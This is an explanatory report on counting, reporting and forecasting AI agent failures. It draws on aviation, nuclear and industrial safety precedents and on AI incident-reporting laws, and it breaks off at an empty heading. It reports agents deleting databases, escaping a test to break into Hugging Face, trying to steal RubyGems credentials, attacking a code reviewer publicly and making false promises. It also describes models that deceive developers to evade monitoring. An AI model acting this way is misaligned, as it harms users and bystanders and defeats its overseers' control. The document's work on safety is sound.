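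*Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards and certification body BSI, reports that 75 per cent of organisations in BSI's October study had experienced an AI failure in the past year. "AI failure" could mean anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to a data breach, a wider range of problems than EMA asked about, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports that 47 per cent had a formal process for managing AI incidents. In BSI's 2025 survey, according to IT Brief UK, 29 per cent had a framework for managing them and 32 per cent had a process for recording AI problems. If the two questions about managing incidents are comparable, companies have become considerably better prepared within a year, though most still have no formal process.

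All of these surveys count the companies that report an incident, not the number of failures, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well agents behave. Even a rare failure becomes likely after enough tasks. As companies use agents more, the share reporting an incident can therefore approach 100 per cent while the agents improve.

In September 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those, 40 per cent, or roughly a third of everyone surveyed, said they had changed their AI policy or framework in response. This is the closest of these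 figures to a measure of institutional learning, but it probably overstates that learning, because a new policy changes little until people follow it. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, said, "The gap is between what's written down and what's enforced."

### Counting failures from public posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues instead searched users' public posts for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and of related behaviour that was either covert or misaligned but not both. They gathered 3,391,950 posts from the social network X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026, that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 posts scored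 at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The scoring was reasonably careful. On 52 test posts, Claude agreed with the combined judgement of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents received a 5, the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence or minor misbehaviour. None received a 9. The only 8 went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code from matplotlib, a widely used programming library. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that incompetence could explain several of the most harmful incidents, including deleted databases.

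Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not explain the whole increase. The Centre has continued counting through its Loss of Control Observatory. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's number. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives July's total as 306, or about ten a day, the same rate as in February and March. If the method stayed the same, the summer jump looks more like a return to an earlier level than a continuous climb.

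These counts depend on how many tasks people give to AI, how often it fails at them, and what share of the failures people notice and post. A change in any one of these could produce the whole rise from 65 to 319. All the numbers in the table below are invented except those two totals.

| Scenario | Tasks in the month | Failures | Share posted | Incidents counted | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
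| First month | 10 million | 1,000 | 6.5% | 65 | 6.5 |
| Last month, if use grew | 49 million | 4,900 | 6.5% | 319 | 6.5 |
| Last month, if attention grew | 10 million | 1,000 | 31.9% | 319 | 31.9 |
| Last month, if AI failed more often | 10 million | 4,900 | 6.5% | 319 | 31.9 |

AI developers have the data to calculate incidents per task, which would show whether growing use explains the rise. This rate would not show whether people are paying more attention or the AI is behaving worse, since both produce 31.9 incidents per million tasks. To tell these apart, auditors would have to examine a random sample of tasks every month by the same method, whether or not anyone complained. With the table's numbers, a sample of 100,000 tasks would contain about ten failures in the first month. In the last month it would contain about 49 if the AI had become worse, and still about ten if people had only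 become more likely to post about failures. The auditors would also have to compare similar tasks and permissions.

Public posts are a particularly weak guide to what happens inside companies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that confidentiality keeps many professional developers from sharing what they see, and that X attracts technology enthusiasts. A hospital or an insurer could have many failures that are never counted because no one posts about them.

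### Where caution failed and where it was missing

The PocketOS incident comes closest to a failure despite caution. The company had the agent working on a test system and kept backups, but both protections depended on details of Railway's service that the company had not understood. Even so, a company that strictly applied least privilege would not have left a working token where the agent could read it.

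Lemkin gave the Replit agent cautious instructions, but nothing enforced them, and he had kept using the agent after seeing it ignore them. There was no sign of caution in the cryptocurrency treasury case, where an agent that talked to strangers could give away a fortune without anyone's approval. Grok lacked a check on whether its promises corresponded to anything real. Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage after Kiro, its coding agent, deleted and rebuilt an environment, but Amazon has not published enough detail to show which limits were in force.

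Published cases like these make caution look less effective than it is. More of EMA's respondents reported a near miss than a measurable effect, but every failure described here became known because the agent had done something wrong, usually harming someone. If the retailer's payment system blocked a hundred £480 refunds, nobody outside the company might hear about it.

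## Reporting and investigating failures so that others learn

When a clerk stops the £480 refund, the retailer learns about a fault in its agent, but other firms using the same agent don't hear about it. For them to benefit, somebody has to investigate the fault and report it, which the retailer has little reason to do for its own sake.

The manager has to tell someone outside the company, such as the agent's supplier or a public body. The retailer also has to save the evidence before anyone changes or deletes it: the customer's email, the order record, the agent's log, its instructions and permissions, and the exact version of the model. An investigator can then look for the cause by rerunning the request with one thing changed. If the agent drafts £480 with the mistyped amount in the email and £48 without it, the email is the source of the error. A model can respond differently to the same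 request, so this may take dozens of runs.

The finding then has to reach other users in a form they can apply. If a shop's agent gets a refund wrong, a hospital could use a warning that the agent may copy a number from a message even when an official record is available, but not a report of the refund error alone. Finally, someone has to test the repair on the original request and variations of it, and test it again some months later in case a new model has brought the fault back.

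A gap early in this sequence undermines every later step. Without the log and the model version, nobody can reproduce the failure, and without a known cause, a published report can only describe what happened.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

For half a century, American aviation has had a scheme for sharing such lessons. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided high ground on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after misunderstanding an ambiguous clearance. That December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake, and their plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

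According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United had shared its warning only within the company. But AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, cites Linda Connell, who later directed the reporting system, as saying that United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, which did not know what to do with the information. The warning did not reach the TWA crew in either account.

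The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975 and had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the agency that the FAA could not receive the reports itself, since few pilots will confess a mistake to the body that can suspend their licence. In April 1976 NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. The FAA still pays for NASA's programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and offers limited immunity as the incentive to use it.

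The FAA may still find that a pilot who files a report broke a rule, but the pilot avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years, and must have sent the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it. A federal regulation quoted in NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

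Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter to clarify details. They then remove the identifying details, send the strip with the reporter's name back to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroy the original. Reports selected for full analysis go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter has published lessons from them since 1979.

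If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed that pilots might struggle to see some taxiway markings in bad weather and promised to enlarge and move a painted cross. Another alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. These figures show that people trust and use the system, but they do not measure how many accidents it has prevented.

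ASRS cannot order a repair, and because its reports are voluntary, they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic kept many aircraft on the ground that year, so the drop is not evidence that each flight became safer. Destroying the original reports protects the people who filed them but prevents anyone from reopening a case. Accidents are investigated by a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence and publishes what it finds.

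Anonymity would be harder to provide in an equivalent system for AI. ASRS protects individual pilots, who are hard to identify among thousands of others. Only a few developers make the leading AI models, so a detailed description of a failure may identify the model even after an analyst deletes every name. The people best placed to report, such as the retailer's clerk or an engineer, would need protection from their employers as well as from a regulator.

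### How people respond to near misses

A reporting system is of little use if readers draw the wrong lesson from the reports, and research on near misses suggests that they often do. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures because managers count near misses as successes. In one experiment, participants rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They tended to judge the lucky manager as they would a successful one.

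In a second experiment, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors had to decide whether to take a risk with a simulated Mars rover. According to the Dillon and Tinsley companion document, all participants saw data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices. The near misses had made the danger feel smaller, even though the stated probability of failure had not changed.

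Some of this response may be reasonable, since a system that keeps surviving storms may be sturdier than its designers thought. But survival is a poor reason to relax when people already know the odds, or when luck alone prevented the harm.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people underestimate future danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and are more inclined to take precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. This finding comes from their abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. If the retailer's clerk catches nine wrong refunds in ten, nine blocked refunds suggest that about one more has already gone out, but the manager could read them as proof that the clerk is doing a good job.

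These experiments tested individuals' decisions about imagined risks. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied real organisations, using the record of orbital launches from 1957 to 2004. They compared how each organisation's past successes and failures affected its later performance. They found that organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. The size of the failure also affected how much they learned.

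The launch record is better evidence that organisations can learn from big failures than from small ones. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) notes that launch failures are high-profile and hard to conceal. They are also investigated at great length. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven people, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. No company will investigate a failure that thoroughly when all it led to was a refund. Madsen himself still recommended learning from smaller, cheaper mistakes, as Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts* reports.

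In a 2016 study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger. A cautious company should therefore expect to learn from an agent that nearly deletes its customer database, but may well learn nothing from one that quietly ignores a minor instruction.

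Diane Vaughan's sociological study *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how this kind of blindness can develop among conscientious people. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket and seven people died. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers had first found heat damage to one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. The design allowed for no such damage, but after investigating, they calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. After more flights returned with damaged seals, they came to treat the damage as normal.

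Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their own rules, which allowed them to use each safe return to justify the next launch. One disaster, reconstructed afterwards, cannot show how often this process ends badly, because organisations also accept many anomalies that turn out to be harmless. But the case does show how a warning can carry less weight when earlier failures did not end in disaster.

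The Challenger accident also shows why records should include uneventful operations. The presidential commission that investigated it found that, the night before the shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C), managers had looked for a link between temperature and seal damage only among flights with damaged seals, where none was obvious. The link was clear across all flights, with heat damage to seals on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

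### Public databases of AI failures

AI does not yet have a large-scale equivalent of ASRS. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that AI reporting schemes are not widespread, and that there is little guidance on which organisations should run them or what each should do.

The best-known voluntary collection is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began work on in late 2018. Members of the public submit incidents, mostly from news reports and other published accounts, and editors review them. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

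A company about to give a coding agent access to live data can read about the Replit deletion in these collections and separate its databases first. But an editor working from press coverage of the deletion cannot inspect Replit's logs or rerun the agent. The collections also miss failures that nobody publicises, including most near misses, so their totals depend heavily on what journalists find interesting. They also don't include the number of tasks that went well.

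*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) advises companies to start by bringing their legal and engineering work together, and governments to start with AI security incidents. The first suggestion addresses an obstacle to reporting, since the engineers who understand a failure often need a lawyer's permission to describe it. Starting with security is also sensible, because companies already have staff and procedures for reporting breaches. But it would leave out many failures that involve no breach, such as Grok's made-up review queue.

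### What the law requires in December 2026

Four recent laws contain reporting duties for the most capable models. Two of those duties are in force, and two begin in January 2027.

| Law | In force | Who must report | Usual deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office |
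| California, SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

The three state laws share a definition of what developers must report. It appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the RAISE Act text from the New York State Assembly (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

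- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

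The statutes' definition of catastrophic risk requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold, often quoted as 50 deaths or $1 billion, applies only to the second category. For stolen weights or loss of control, one injury is enough, and the fourth category requires no injury.

Even so, the threshold for reporting is high. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not fall into the first category. The laws also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, although a model trained with less may eventually be just as capable.

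In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was injured and the damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. The models had bypassed their restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to establish was that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under any of the three laws. A developer may need to investigate an incident to decide whether the definition applies, even though reports are meant to prompt investigations.

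In Europe, the duty to report depends on what counts as a "serious incident". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. One serious injury can therefore be enough to require a report. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use, and it fits general-purpose models poorly. For example, "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks.

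The European Commission has tried to fill that gap. Its guidelines and code of practice both treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code allows two days for an initial report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Neither document binds a court, and it is still unclear whether the Act covers near misses or models that a developer uses only internally.

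OpenAI reported its agents' breach of Hugging Face to the AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and some tried to steal users' credentials. The difference suggests that the wording leaves companies a lot of discretion.

### Companies that only use AI

The retailer has no duty to report under any of the rules in the table. As MultiState (2025) points out, SB 53 applies to companies that develop models, not to businesses that use AI tools with their customers. New York and Illinois have followed the same approach. All three states let members of the public submit reports, but officials' duty to review covers only the developers' reports.

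The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 73, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a major disruption. A company that uses the system must also inform the provider and the authority. This is the closest European law comes to making cautious adopters share what they learn, but it would not normally cover a refund agent. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

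Older laws may still require a report about the consequences. If an agent in Europe deletes customers' personal data, the company may have 72 hours to notify a data-protection authority. That notice would cover the lost data but need not explain why the agent deleted it.

These rules did not cover the PocketOS deletion. No one was injured and the loss was far below $1 billion, so Anthropic, whose model the agent was running, would not have had to report it under the state definition. PocketOS and Railway, which held most of the evidence, are not frontier developers. The public learned what happened because PocketOS's founder chose to write about it.

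### Thin reports and missing evidence

When an incident does qualify, the state receives little information about it. The developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description. The California and New York forms also record whether the incident involved internal use. Later additions are optional. California will start publishing information from the reports in 2027, but only in anonymised, combined form. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions sent to lawmakers may omit trade secrets.

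The laws also omit a general duty to preserve evidence. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of documents they publish, such as safety frameworks, for five years, but they could report a failure on time and then delete the logs that would explain it. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) likewise criticizes the states for not specifying what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. New York's new office can consider requiring more information after an incident, which may narrow the gap there.

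The European code is stronger on this point. Developers that sign it agree to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis in their reports, and to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years. Its weakness is that signing is voluntary. California officials have also been considering changes to the state's rules since July.

### Why companies stay silent

A company that reports a failure takes on the risks of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to others. Customers may leave, competitors may learn about its systems, and an injured customer's lawyer may ask for the report. Exempting a report from public-records requests does not by itself keep it out of a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that share nothing.

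A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may have less to report. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so they can report less by assessing less. California's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom that is a small sum.

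ASRS deals with this by giving people something valuable in return for reporting. The European code offers some protection, since a report under it is not an admission of wrongdoing. The California and New York laws provide confidentiality but no immunity. Full immunity would be hard to justify for a company whose product had hurt someone, and even in aviation the FAA's waiver excludes accidents. A more modest policy would protect prompt reports of near misses, where there is no victim to compensate.

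### The case against broader duties

This doesn't mean that every company should have to report every failure. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* records sceptics' warnings that a broad mandate would raise compliance costs and the risk of litigation. Small firms would be affected most because, unlike frontier developers, they can't afford a reporting department. California's legislators cited the burden on smaller companies as a reason for limiting their law to frontier developers.

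Noise may be the more serious objection. Suppose 10,000 companies each reported one wrong draft a week. The 520,000 reports a year would be nearly five times what ASRS received in 2023. If two analysts spent 15 minutes each on every report, the work would require about 150 full-time staff. Most of the reports would describe copying errors, and an important one could easily get lost among them. Companies worried about liability might also have lawyers write the reports, and a vague report takes as long to process as an informative one.

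*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. It presents disclosure laws like SB 53 as a way to gather that evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that mandatory transparency is a better starting point than prescriptive rules, which can't keep up with how fast the technology changes. Both arguments support collecting information, but neither shows how much each company should supply.

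The objections about cost and noise are strongest against detailed individual reports of trivial errors. Arnold and Llerena suggest less burdensome forms, including periodic reports, combined and anonymised figures, and a brief notice during an emergency with the details to follow. A sensible scheme could ask for simple counts of ordinary mistakes and reserve full reports for events that are alarming whether or not they cause harm, such as an agent evading a permission check. The retailer would then report in one line every three months that its agent had handled 2,600 refund requests and written five wrong drafts, none of which were paid. If the agent found a way around the payment block, the retailer would report that separately and keep the logs.

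## Estimating large accidents from small ones

Suppose the retailer and thousands of other companies did report their agents' failures every three months. A regulator could add up the wrong refunds, but could not tell from the total how often an agent is likely to do something ruinous, such as emptying a company's bank account. Safety specialists in other industries have worked on this problem for almost a century, and their methods are useful in some conditions and badly misleading in others.

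### Heinrich's ratio

The oldest method is a simple ratio. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn this as a triangle ever since. If the ratio were fixed, a factory with 900 harmless accidents a year would have about three major injuries, and halving the harmless accidents would halve the major injuries. Heinrich also held that harmless accidents and major injuries mostly have the same causes.

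Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes a search for the original research that found nothing beyond Heinrich's own books. The description of the 330 accidents changed between editions, without any sign of new data. In the first edition the accidents all had the same cause, in the second they were similar, and in the third they all happened to the same person. The fourth edition, in 1959, gave the source as a study of more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that more than 4,500 of those would have to be no-injury accidents, and companies rarely kept records of such accidents.

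Many people who quote the ratio also misunderstand what it counts. Heinrich's "major injury" was any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, which in practice meant almost anything that needed more than first aid. Manuele mentions a safety director who thought one death and 30 injuries that led to days off work had confirmed the ratio, but Heinrich would have counted all 31 as major injuries.

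American insurance data show that small injuries can fall much faster than large ones. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of workers' compensation claims below $2,000 fell about three times as steeply as the number between $10,000 and $50,000, and about five times as steeply as the number above $50,000. A company with this pattern that tracked only its total number of claims would have overestimated its progress against the worst injuries.

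Small accidents can still help predict large ones. Yorio and Moore (2018) tested this in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, using American mining records from 2000 to 2012. The data covered 27,446 mines, most of them sand and gravel operations, according to *The "safety triangle"* (2018), an interview published by NIOSH, the federal institute where the study was done. For each mine, Yorio and Moore compared one year's accidents with whether anyone died there the next year.

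Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the following year by 6.6, and each additional reportable accident without injury multiplied them by 1.08. Mine size explained part of this, since mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind. After adjusting for hours worked and for the other types of accident, the figures fell to 1.37 and 1.02. Injuries of intermediate severity, including those that made people miss days of work, no longer predicted deaths. When Yorio and Moore sorted injuries by the number of days lost instead, the pattern was closer to a triangle. They concluded that a fixed ratio is "not realistic", though mines with more low-severity accidents did have more deaths later. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of the same agency's records, also found that lesser incidents can predict deaths the following year, with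 significant caveats.

Yorio and Moore suggest a reason why accidents that hurt nobody predicted deaths when many injuries did not. About three quarters of the 22,140 accidents without injury were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, and any of these could have killed someone standing underneath. A rockfall in an empty tunnel is therefore stronger evidence that someone will die than a sprained ankle is, even though the sprain does more harm.

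### The Texas City refinery explosion

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 showed that the company had been counting the wrong accidents. Workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Faulty instruments hid the rising level. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour ignited, probably when an idling pickup truck backfired. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

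BP believed that safety at the refinery was improving even as leaks became more frequent. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a July 2004 presentation in which local managers told a senior executive that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". Leaks from pipes and vessels, however, had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these leaks but did not use the figures to manage the refinery. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion found that employees thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes.

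The injury rate was a poor guide because a leak that hurts nobody does not affect it. Rules about ladders and seat belts can lower the rate while the valves and gauges deteriorate. BP made this worse in 2003 by dropping the completion of process-safety repairs and other follow-up work from its bonus formula. The refinery completed 95 per cent of that work on time in 2002, but only 79 per cent in 2004. Federal inspectors could miss the same problems because they concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates.

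Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the board counted the development and tracking of safety performance indicators among the industry's advances. Leaks are a better indicator of explosion risk than sprains. But a single disaster cannot establish how many leaks to expect for each explosion, and other refineries may have had just as many leaks without an explosion.

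A company could easily repeat BP's mistake with AI. If the retailer's agent goes from five wrong drafts a quarter to one, the company has good evidence that copying errors have become rarer, but almost none about whether the agent will try to get round the payment block.

### Scoring events by how close they came

Nuclear regulators found a way to give more weight to the most important events. In 1978 a review group advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rely more on operating experience when estimating accident risk. The commission set up its accident sequence precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event in a known chain of failures that can lead to reactor core damage.

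American nuclear plants must by law report failures of safety equipment and other departures from the conditions of their licence. Analysts discard about 85 per cent of these reports as unimportant. For each of the others that needs a detailed analysis, they take a risk model of that particular plant, enter whatever failed as having failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two versions of the score:

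- If something has disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability of core damage given that disturbance.
- If a piece of equipment was broken but nobody had needed it yet, the score is the amount by which the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. The most recent significant precursor on the commission's list is a 2002 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which scored six in a thousand. The core was undamaged, but the plant had cracked nozzles and a deteriorating reactor vessel head, and debris might have blocked the supply of recirculated cooling water in an emergency.

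Analysts also look for faults that overlapped in time. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it has been out of order since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was down for maintenance for five days that month, the plant had no working emergency generator on those days. By comparing two routine entries in the maintenance records, analysts may therefore find a serious event that nobody noticed at the time.

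An invented example shows how the arithmetic could work for an AI agent. A software company uses an agent to clear out old files. Three barriers protect its customer database: the agent's instructions to leave the database alone, a permission check that should refuse the deletion, and a backup. Twelve times a year the agent misreads its instructions and tries to delete the database. The permission check fails 5 per cent of the time, and the backup turns out to be unusable 2 per cent of the time. If those two failures are independent, the expected number of catastrophes a year is:

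12 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.012

That is one every 83 years, and the company can calculate it without ever having lost a database.

Now suppose the backup is stored in the same place as the data, so that an access token with overly broad permissions can delete both, as happened at PocketOS. When tested separately, the check still fails 5 per cent of the time and the backup 2 per cent, but they fail together 1 per cent of the time. The expected number of catastrophes becomes 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years.

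| | Independent barriers | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both remaining barriers fail | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| Chance that the backup fails once the check has failed | 2% | 20% |

The agent made twelve attempts in both cases, and each safeguard had the same individual record, so the tenfold difference would not appear in an ordinary incident report. The company could discover it by testing the backup when the permission check has failed. The check fails only about three times in five years of normal operation, but engineers could stage the failure 14 times in an afternoon on a copy of the system. Those tests would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a backup that fails one time in five.

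### How well the precursor method has worked

The programme's first major report covered 1969 to 1979. According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), analysts went through about 19,400 plant reports, found 169 precursors, and estimated 2.3 severe core-damage accidents per thousand reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was only 0.16 per thousand. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, additional protective features and fewer linked failures.

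The later record gives a rough check on these numbers. A fleet of 100 reactors would have had about ten such accidents between 1980 and 2024 at the first rate, and fewer than one at the second. American power reactors had none, so the second estimate looks much closer, although this is not a clean test because the plants kept changing. Sattison also warns against using the programme's reports to judge the overall trend in risk, because its selection rules and models changed so often.

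The scores matter far more than the number of events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, a year with 165 plant reports. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, though they were less than 3 per cent of the events.

AI companies could already use this method for some dangers. For example, any firm can list the safeguards between its agent and its database, then test each one. But the nuclear programme had advantages that AI lacks. Reporting was compulsory, and the commission had its own inspectors permanently at every plant, so a company could not easily hide a failure. Analysts also had studies that described how a reactor accident unfolds and estimated the probabilities of the steps.

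Even with those advantages, analysts could not assess every event. The report for 1990 identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to assess or had too little information about. An AI programme would probably have many more such cases. Researchers can describe ways an AI system might take control of its developer's computers, but they have no operating record from which to estimate how likely each step is.

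### Forecasting from a model's worst responses

Precursor analysis starts with failures that have already happened. A language model may also have failures that never appear in a test of a thousand requests but will appear once people send it millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly Anthropic researchers, tried to predict these failures from the small test alone.

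They began by measuring each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, because a model's answers to the same request vary. If a model gives dangerous instructions in three out of 10,000 responses to a request, its elicitation probability is 0.03 per cent, and anyone who tried the request once would almost certainly conclude that the model was safe. These probabilities vary a great deal between requests, and much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

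Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. It is a reasonable forecast of the worst request among *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests how *Q*(*n*) should grow as *n* increases. Jones and colleagues assumed one of the theory's standard patterns, the Gumbel distribution, which gives the formula:

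−log *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*⁻ᵏ

*A* and *k* are constants that depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of request. Jones and colleagues estimated them by transforming the formula into a straight line and fitting it to the ten highest values in the test. They then extended the line to larger values of *n*.

This simplified example uses invented numbers and only two measured points. In a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the single worst has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the worst request in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. According to the formula, each further tenfold increase in requests reduces it by a third of its current value.

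| Number of requests | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst request | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The developer has probably seen no failures in ordinary testing, but it has reason to expect that among 100,000 requests, one will cause a failure about once in 60 tries.

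### How accurate the forecasts were

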